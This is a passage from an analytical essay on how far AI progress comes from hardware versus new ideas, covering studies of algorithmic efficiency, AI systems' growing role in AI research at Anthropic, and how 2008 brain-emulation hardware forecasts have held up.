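Another measure is the lowest price of reaching a given score on a test. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this price fell about 13-fold a year on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the 13-fold rate from 2023, though rougher evidence suggests a similar pace since late 2021.

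The 13-fold fall combines the effects of cheaper chips, better methods and thinner profit margins, which Roodman and Bye don't separate in their summary. But they say that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. Their comparisons only work on a logarithmic scale, so this ratio implies that the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold each year. On that scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a sixth of the fall.

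Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, separate the causes more carefully. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the cost of the hardware. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining threefold gain a year to better methods. That is between 48% and 68% of the total on a logarithmic scale, more than either chips or competition contributed.

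Multiplying the threefold gain from methods by the 1.5-fold gain from computing gives about 4.6-fold a year, well short of 13-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, which could explain the rest. The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The later rate is close to the combined gain from methods and computing. This could be a coincidence, because the studies cover different tests and periods, but it suggests that the 13-fold figure greatly overstates the pace of better methods. One reader pointed out that AI companies also sell at a loss, which makes prices fall faster than costs.

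*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this threefold estimate with the 2024 study's estimate of a halving every eight months and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The figures agree closely, although the 2024 study measures the compute needed to train a model and *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running one.

Although answers have become cheaper, the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and write out much longer chains of reasoning. When *The Price of Progress* compared models at the same cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, so higher spending accounts for roughly half of the apparent technical progress on that test.

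### Removing innovations one at a time

The estimated tenfold yearly gain is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the later model's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient, but Ho points out that the two models' designs are not that different.

Researchers can test which ideas contributed most to progress by putting one old component back into a modern system and measuring how much more computing power it needs to perform equally well. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with small transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and it compares all the words in a passage with one another. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, reads one word at a time and updates a memory as it goes.

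Most of the components saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, would give a 21.7-fold saving, but the complete modern system was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements the team did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the amount of computing typical of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold.

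Ordinary algorithms can behave in the same way. A simple method for sorting *n* items takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, and a better one takes about *n* × log<sub>2</sub> *n*. The better method reduces the number of steps by a factor of 100 for a thousand items and 50,000 for a million, although the algorithm is the same in both cases.

For the networks, the errors that training can remove shrink as a power of the computing power *C*. Write this as *a* × *C*<sup>−α</sup> for the LSTM and *b* × *C*<sup>−β</sup> for the transformer, where β is the larger exponent. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the saving gives

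*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*<sup>*s*</sup>,  *s* = 1 − α/β.

If both exponents were the same, *s* would be zero and the saving would be constant. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern transformers appear to gain about 63% a year over LSTMs as computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. This makes *s* roughly 0.35, so a thousandfold increase in computing power makes the saving from the same invention about 11 times as large. Measured against a plain transformer, the same models show a constant twofold saving and therefore no yearly progress.

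At 2023 budgets, the team's reconstruction contains three parts:

- the change from LSTMs to early transformers: 352-fold
- a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more text: 3.7-fold
- everything that helps equally at any scale: 2.6-fold.

Together they give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the 2024 estimate is 6.5 times as large. Measured logarithmically, the two parts that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. A developer limited to 10<sup>16</sup> operations might have gained just 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law in ten years.

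The large numbers come from extrapolating trends in tiny models across several orders of magnitude. The comparison may also put the LSTM at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning to scale up transformers and much less time on LSTMs. When the team changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The finding that a few ideas depend on scale and most do not is therefore more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

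### How much of it is better data

Some of the gain may come from better training text rather than better network design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the newest text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

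The newest recipe and the newest text together gave a gain of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, although their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to 44. As in the removal experiments, improvements that look independent partly replace one another. The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes program code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English prose.

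Choosing better training text is a different kind of progress from discovering how a mind works. In one recent method, engineers train a small program to recognise text that improves a model's performance, then keep the text it selects. Someone had to come up with this method, but much of the work is trial and error. The "better methods" measured in these studies therefore include much that isn't design insight in the sense used here, and insight may account for less of the progress than the percentages above suggest.

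Patel and Han think better methods were valuable mainly for making large amounts of computing power usable, and they warn against concluding that new designs hardly mattered. As networks grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become impossibly slow. A change that prevents these problems may save no computing power on a small model. Text for large models may also need less careful selection, because they have the capacity to learn from almost anything.

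### Ideas that help at any scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides innovations into those that need a lot of computing power to be useful and those that help with or without it. The first group includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word, and the transformer. The second includes layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a sensible range; a better way of recording the order of words; and FlashAttention, which reduces the time a chip spends moving data. The paper attributes a large portion of the gains to the second group.

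Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller gains from such ideas. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. FlashAttention saves time and energy but does not change the number of arithmetic operations, so its savings don't appear in a study that counts operations. Normalisation saved only a little computing power in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, but it also makes training more reliable.

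An idea that helps only at scale might still take little computing power to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them would have been possible under a strict limit on computing power, such as eight H100 chips or the amount of computing used to train GPT-2. For the innovations that used significant resources, the computing power required doubled every year.

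This suggests that a shortage of computers would not stop people from having ideas. However, counting innovations treats them all as equally important, and the removal experiments suggest that one or two were worth more than all the rest together, so it matters a great deal which half could still be found under the limit. Researchers with small computers might also discover a valuable method and fail to recognise it, because it looks no better than the old one at the sizes they can test. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5.

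### Whether researchers can replace computers

If more or cleverer researchers could make up for a lack of experiments, insight would be a fairly independent input. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the total research effort as

*F* = (γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>,

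where *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the work of researchers, and γ sets their relative weight. When σ is above 1, each can largely replace the other. When it is near zero, they only work together, as ten drivers with one car get nowhere faster than one driver.

One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, the two must be easy to substitute. On this interpretation, σ is 2.58. If computing power and researchers are given equal weight, ten times as many researchers sharing the same computers would then produce about 4.6 times the research effort.

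The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Since the best models keep growing, each experiment costs more every year, even though each operation gets cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

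Neither result is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which was OpenAI's reported ratio in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of large experiments at the same value in every year. The first version has better data, but accounting for the size of the best models completely changed its answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. The correct answer may depend on how well researchers can predict the results of large experiments from small ones, and the work on scale gives some reason to doubt that they can do this well.

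### Two inputs or one

The claim that AGI needs design insight as well as hardware is consistent with these measurements, but it needs rewording because it suggests two separate quantities, each with its own trend and finishing date. In the record, they look more like complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. The transformer's gain was perhaps 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017 and several hundredfold at the much larger budgets of 2023, though the underlying idea was the same.

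Computing power can still substitute for insight, as the earlier discussion of that trade-off assumed. A company could in principle match a modern model with an enormous LSTM, but the ratio of the computing power the LSTM needs to what the modern model needs grows with the performance it has to reach. In Sandberg's model of emulation, by contrast, more of one requirement can't make up for a shortage of another.

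A forecast based on hardware alone leaves out the contribution of ideas, which was Vinge's worry, but a trend in efficiency may continue only while budgets grow. If spending on computers levels off in the early 2030s, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies, measured progress in methods could slow at the same time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that attempts to limit progress in algorithms will probably fail if they leave computing power unlimited, because existing ideas can become more useful as computing power grows, even if nobody invents new ones.

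The connection may be partly historical. Researchers whose budgets grew every year had good reason to choose methods that suited bigger budgets, and they might find others if budgets froze. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and three separate uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks. Whether any of them limits progress depends on how easily the others can replace it.

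### Abilities that no earlier method had

A compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method could have reached the same performance with enough computing power. If no amount would have been enough, the ratio has no finite value, and the study has to leave that innovation out. The innovations left out for this reason may be the ones that matter most for AGI.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, seems to have given models new abilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that more of this training has let models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of computing at the time of use. It works largely by teaching them to use longer chains of reasoning and tools such as search productively. Similarly, training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making it any better at predicting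 text, the skill that most efficiency studies test.

There are few estimates for this later stage of training because companies publish little about it. Ho's essay cites savings of 5- to 30-fold for typical individual techniques and about tenfold for the first reasoning models. These figures also cover only tests that older models could partly pass.

The studies also start late. A comparison that begins in 2012 leaves out the contribution of neural networks, the procedure for training them and the LSTM, because all three already existed. Price data have the same limitation, since nobody can track the price of reaching a given test score until some model has reached it. Companies may also prepare their models specifically for well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is on untested work.

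*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability in an economic model of AI research. When the technology improves by 1%, each unit of computing power does η% more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Most of the studies described here estimate something like η. AGI depends more on μ, because AGI is defined by the range of work a system can do. An efficiency study can start only after some system has reached the performance level being studied, so it can't measure how many new ideas the remaining tasks will require.

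## What current AI systems show about the need for new ideas

The origins, abilities and limits of the strongest AI systems of 2026 help in judging how many new ideas AGI still needs.

### Five changes of method since 2017

Every leading AI model is still a transformer, according to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*. Google researchers introduced this design in 2017. Older networks such as the LSTM read text one word at a time, and some already used attention, an operation that compares words. The new idea was to drop the word-by-word reading so that a chip could process a whole passage at once. This was a real invention, and it succeeded partly because it suited the graphics chips of the day.

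Large-scale pretraining means training a network to predict the next word across a large collection of text before giving it any particular job. Around 1950, Claude Shannon measured how predictable English is, and by the early 2000s researchers had neural networks predicting words. The networks then grew, and OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion adjustable numbers and could translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples. Hardware made the old idea of pretraining workable, although someone had to commit to it before knowing the results.

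A pretrained network continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Training on human feedback makes it more likely to answer. People pick the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the first network towards answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core of the method in 2017, and OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions in 2022. The method was a modest new idea that combined older techniques, and it mostly made existing abilities easier to use.

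Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became prominent in 2024 with OpenAI's o1. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Learning from reward is decades old, but it needs a learner that sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 64 attempts produce a success on about one problem in 16,000, and the network learns almost nothing. If the chance is 5%, 64 attempts produce at least one success on about 96% of problems. Pretraining raised the chance of success enough for learning from reward to work. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models trained this way.

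Building long-running agents is mostly engineering. A developer puts the model in a loop where it runs a command, receives the result and chooses the next command, for hours if necessary. The surrounding software stores notes and lets one agent pass work to others. Until 2025, Anthropic's staff mainly copied short pieces of code out of a chatbot. Their agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

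Only the transformer on this list is plainly a new idea. In its essay, Anthropic gives much the same account of the wider record. It names the transformer and mixture-of-experts models as rare breakthroughs, though even mixture-of-experts goes back to 1991. It says such ideas arrive years apart, and describes the rest of progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But a list of successes makes progress look easier than it was. In 2017, nobody could be sure which of hundreds of old ideas deserved a thousand times more computing power, and choosing well took insight that hardware improvements did not provide.

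None of the five copied a brain. Artificial neurons are loosely modeled on real ones, and reinforcement learning draws partly on studies of animals, but nobody needed a connectome or a synapse's update rule to develop any of the five. Koene expected that further insights might have to come from the brain. Progress in these years doesn't support that, though he was writing about what happens once spending on computers stops growing.

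### What the resulting systems can do

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's summary, that length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These figures imply a doubling about every three months, slightly faster than the four months Anthropic gives as the recent trend.

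Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, the model also completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest the model can do work that would take an expert several working days.

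Progress in mathematics was faster still. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros of a certain function that behave as the hypothesis predicts. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

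NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* recounts that Alpöge had spent years preparing for the Riemann hypothesis. He steered Claude towards the right approach by analogy with a simpler case, and near the end Claude's contributions went beyond his expertise. Anthropic distinguishes this work, which produced new mathematics, from Claude's computer-checked version of Fermat's Last Theorem, where people already had a proof and only the checking was new. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports another AI result, a proof that the equations of fluid motion are fundamentally flawed.

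These results are hard to reconcile with the view that such systems only repeat what they have read. They also undermine Byrnes's comparison of the undiscovered core of intelligence to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A system without that core has now found the proof, so it might also help find the core.

New AGI designs are harder to evaluate than mathematical proofs. A proof checker can determine whether a finished proof is valid, but researchers have to train a new network design to learn whether it thinks better, and a small test may not predict how it will perform at full size.

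### What they still do badly

Current AI systems can sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete reliably. In METR's February 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 14.5 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour. A company that needs dependable work could therefore trust it only with much shorter jobs than the first figure suggests. On the most open-ended programming jobs inside Anthropic, where nobody has specified the solution, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude.

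Choosing what to work on is a larger weakness. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps when it has to choose goals. METR reached a similar view in November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply to the findings quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

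Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. The improvement is informative, but the percentages don't show how the models' judgement compares with researchers' overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked only moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

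Current AI systems also lag behind people at physical work. Kurir's *Pametniji od pacova*, a Serbian article about the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, notes that robots are still surprisingly hard to teach to iron or load a dishwasher, despite enormous investment in humanoid machines. AGI as defined here concerns cognitive work, so a robot's clumsiness isn't by itself evidence that AI falls short of it. It would be evidence if it came from a poor understanding of how objects behave, since engineers and surgeons need that understanding for much of their thinking.

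Current systems do best where somebody else has set the goal and a program can check the answer, the conditions that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks requires. Feedback on research judgement is slow and ambiguous. Developers may need a new idea to train this judgement, or only more patience and data.

### Whether an idea is still missing

In its essay, Anthropic leans towards thinking present methods will be enough, but concedes that nobody knows whether they can produce good research judgement. If they can't, progress might stall until someone finds a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended work, has so far followed the same curve. However, an ability that nobody can measure would not appear in those curves, and an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts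 to flatten. A fair test would be whether scores for judgement keep rising as training grows. If they flatten while scores on checkable tasks still climb, present methods are missing something.

In late 2025, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wanted developers to scale present methods as far as possible because he expected them to form at least a key part of AGI, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. He has proposed a severe test: a system that knows only the physics of the early 1900s must come up with relativity. The Riemann proof doesn't pass this test because Riemann had already posed the problem, whereas Einstein also had to work out what the problem was. Tom Zahavy, also of DeepMind, argues that language models lack the creative leap of human genius, in a paper mentioned in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. He thinks a system should first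 gain physical intuition by running embodied simulations in virtual environments.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks current models fall short in how they generalise. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, because models still apply what they have learned to new situations far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised contest programming for ten thousand hours and wins contests, but may be worse at other work than a gifted student who practised for a hundred. One could test this by counting the examples a model and a person each need to learn an unfamiliar skill, while allowing for everything the person already knew. The mathematical results of 2026, which came after his remarks, only partly counter his argument, because they show that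 models can go beyond their training examples in a field where they had been trained heavily.

Rich Sutton, whose essay on the bitter lesson is a favourite of people who believe in scaling, rejects language models as the route to AGI. In another interview with Patel, in September 2025, he said that they imitate what people write and have no goal in the world. He wants systems that learn continually from the consequences of their own actions. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already does some of this, but a released model usually stops learning, and notes in a file are a poor substitute for continued learning. An emulation with fixed synapses would have the same defect. A direct test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job for a month, without retraining it, and see whether it improved as much as a new employee.

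LeCun wants the largest change. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*. Two months later, he supported this with a calculation, which IT之家 sets out. A typical model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at about three bytes each. That comes to 60–90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second:

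16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, or about 115 terabytes.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't prove his conclusion that text alone will never be enough. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, so we may learn much less from a byte of vision than from a byte of text. People blind from birth receive none of those 115 terabytes and still develop ordinary human intelligence, though they have touch, hearing and movement. Leading models also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, so a limit on learning from text alone would not necessarily apply to them.

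His alternative is called JEPA, for Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture. Let *x* be what a camera sees now and *y* what it sees a moment later. One network, *e*, turns each view into a compact summary, and another, *p*, predicts the later summary from the earlier one. Training reduces

error = ‖*p*(*e*(*x*)) − *e*(*y*)‖².

LeCun illustrates the purpose with a pencil balanced on a fingertip. A child knows that it will fall but not in which direction. A program that had to predict every pixel would waste computation on the direction, while the summary *e*(*y*) can record that the pencil has fallen and leave the direction out. The method can fail, because a network that gives every scene the same summary makes the error zero and learns nothing, so designers have to add something to prevent that. LeCun also uses the example to criticize chatbots, but this is less convincing because language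 models assign probabilities to many possible continuations and can represent uncertainty too.

According to Kurir, LeCun accepts that language models are impressive at writing code and solving mathematical problems, but says that they store and reproduce material without understanding it. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against that second claim. His claim about the physical world remains open but may be tested fairly soon, since AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars and may deploy its model in industry next year. If the model learns physical tasks from far less practice than robots built on language models, LeCun will have identified a missing idea, but he will have been wrong about the need for it if robots built on scaled-up transformers learn to do housework first.

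The proposals overlap more than the rhetoric suggests, since each aims to give AI an ability that small children have. Sutskever wants better generalisation, Sutton wants continual learning, and LeCun wants a model of the physical world. None of these proposals depends on copying a child's brain. The three researchers disagree about whether existing networks can acquire these abilities with new training. If they can, the necessary idea might be no bigger than training on human feedback was.

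### Buying insight with hardware

AI systems could also look for the missing ideas. Whitfill and Wu treated computing power and researchers as separate inputs to AI research, but if a model can do a researcher's work, a company can get more research labour by running more copies, which need only chips. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If agents could supply everything that AGI's designers lack, AGI would mostly need hardware, as whole brain emulation does, and the old contrast between the two would no longer hold.

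How far this goes depends on the work that people still have to do. Let *h* be the share of a project that only people can do, and suppose AI does the rest *a* times as fast. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*).

If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast AI, it could go at most ten times as fast. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did only that part, the limit would be above ten, not counting time spent waiting for experiments.

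Anthropic argues that even a model without good judgement would greatly speed up research, since most progress is trial and error. In removal experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, two ideas supplied most of the gain, which suggests otherwise. Patel and Han's results fit Anthropic's view better, because finding better training text takes a lot of trial and error. Automated trial and error would therefore speed up the search for better training text, but it might not produce another idea as important as the transformer.

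Claude's results as a researcher show both its strength and the limit. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to get to fourfold. Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was

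recovered share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own score and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

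#### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The scale for rating AI's role comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works alone from beginning to end. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, quotes Anthropic's definitions of both terms.

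Anthropic collected internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its models rate how much of the work AI had done. More than 90% of the work reached at least level 3, and none reached level 5. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky.

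The figure could also overstate the change because AI adds to the total amount of work. Suppose Anthropic did 100 units of work in February and Claude led one of them. If staff then used Claude for 34 extra units that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude would lead 35 units out of 134, or 26%, without taking over any work that people had led. Something like this happened in April, when Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Claude's share of the work is also a poor measure of its share of the insight, because a thousand routine repairs may matter less than one decision about what to train.

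The 26% figure could equally understate AI's contribution. It excludes work at level 3, even though a researcher who hands over large parts of a job may finish much sooner. Epoch AI adds that AI might eventually make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital. That would test fairly directly whether companies can get insight by spending on chips instead of researchers. If they can, the share of their research budgets spent on chips rather than salaries should grow, though it might also grow because experiments have become larger.

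#### From busier researchers to faster progress

A researcher can produce far more without the company's models improving much faster. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) estimated in July what this might mean for researchers' overall output. Let *M* be the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. One standard economic formula then gives

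increase in output = *M*<sup>β</sup>.

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.83-fold. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range falls to 2.33–2.66. METR noted that the true gain might be lower still, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or higher, because the formula leaves out AI's help with anything except code.

Staff give much larger figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model put the factor at about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of how much AI increases their output, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on those grounds in May.

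METR then spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on a combined benchmark score that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

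METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so other inputs must have improved faster. For a rough estimate of how much faster, suppose scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute and better methods used to supply 44% of the growth, as in the previous section's example. Computing power then supplied the other 0.56 of the old pace. If it still supplies that much and the total is now 1.9 times the old pace, methods supply 1.34, about three times as much as before. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, they supply a little under twice as much. Here too, "methods" covers more than design insight.

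METR lists reasons why its estimate may be too high or too low (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). The benchmark favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the benchmark has sometimes lagged behind the models' effect on real work. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

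Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that agents working alone account for only a small part of the speed-up so far. This suggests that hardware already supplies some labour, but that people still provide most of the direction. Outsiders can't check how much of the human contribution is insight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

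## Forecasts for both routes and how they have fared

If AI already speeds up AI research, as METR's figures suggest, the date of AGI should be hard to predict. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought emulation would be easier to predict, because it seemed to depend on existing tools and steady trends. Some of the first dated forecasts are now old enough to check.

### The hardware dates of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level of detail in their table. Computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers, and they projected both trends forward. On the faster trend, a million-dollar machine would be able to run a human-sized network of spiking neurons in 2019 and an electrophysiological model in 2033. On the slower trend, the dates were 2042 and 2068.

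The 2019 date was much too early. The spiking network needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, or about 15,000 H100s doing ordinary arithmetic. Even in 2026, a million dollars would buy that many only if each chip cost less than $70.

For a project with $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 11.1 years on the faster trend and 19.1 on the slower, which gives 2008 and 2023. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first supercomputer to pass 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on the TOP500 test. It cost about $600 million. The slower trend was about right, while the faster one was 14 years too early. Part of the error may come from a mistake about prices. The table gives $1 million as the price of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 2008, but a footnote to that entry mentions Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s that year and cost about $100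 million.

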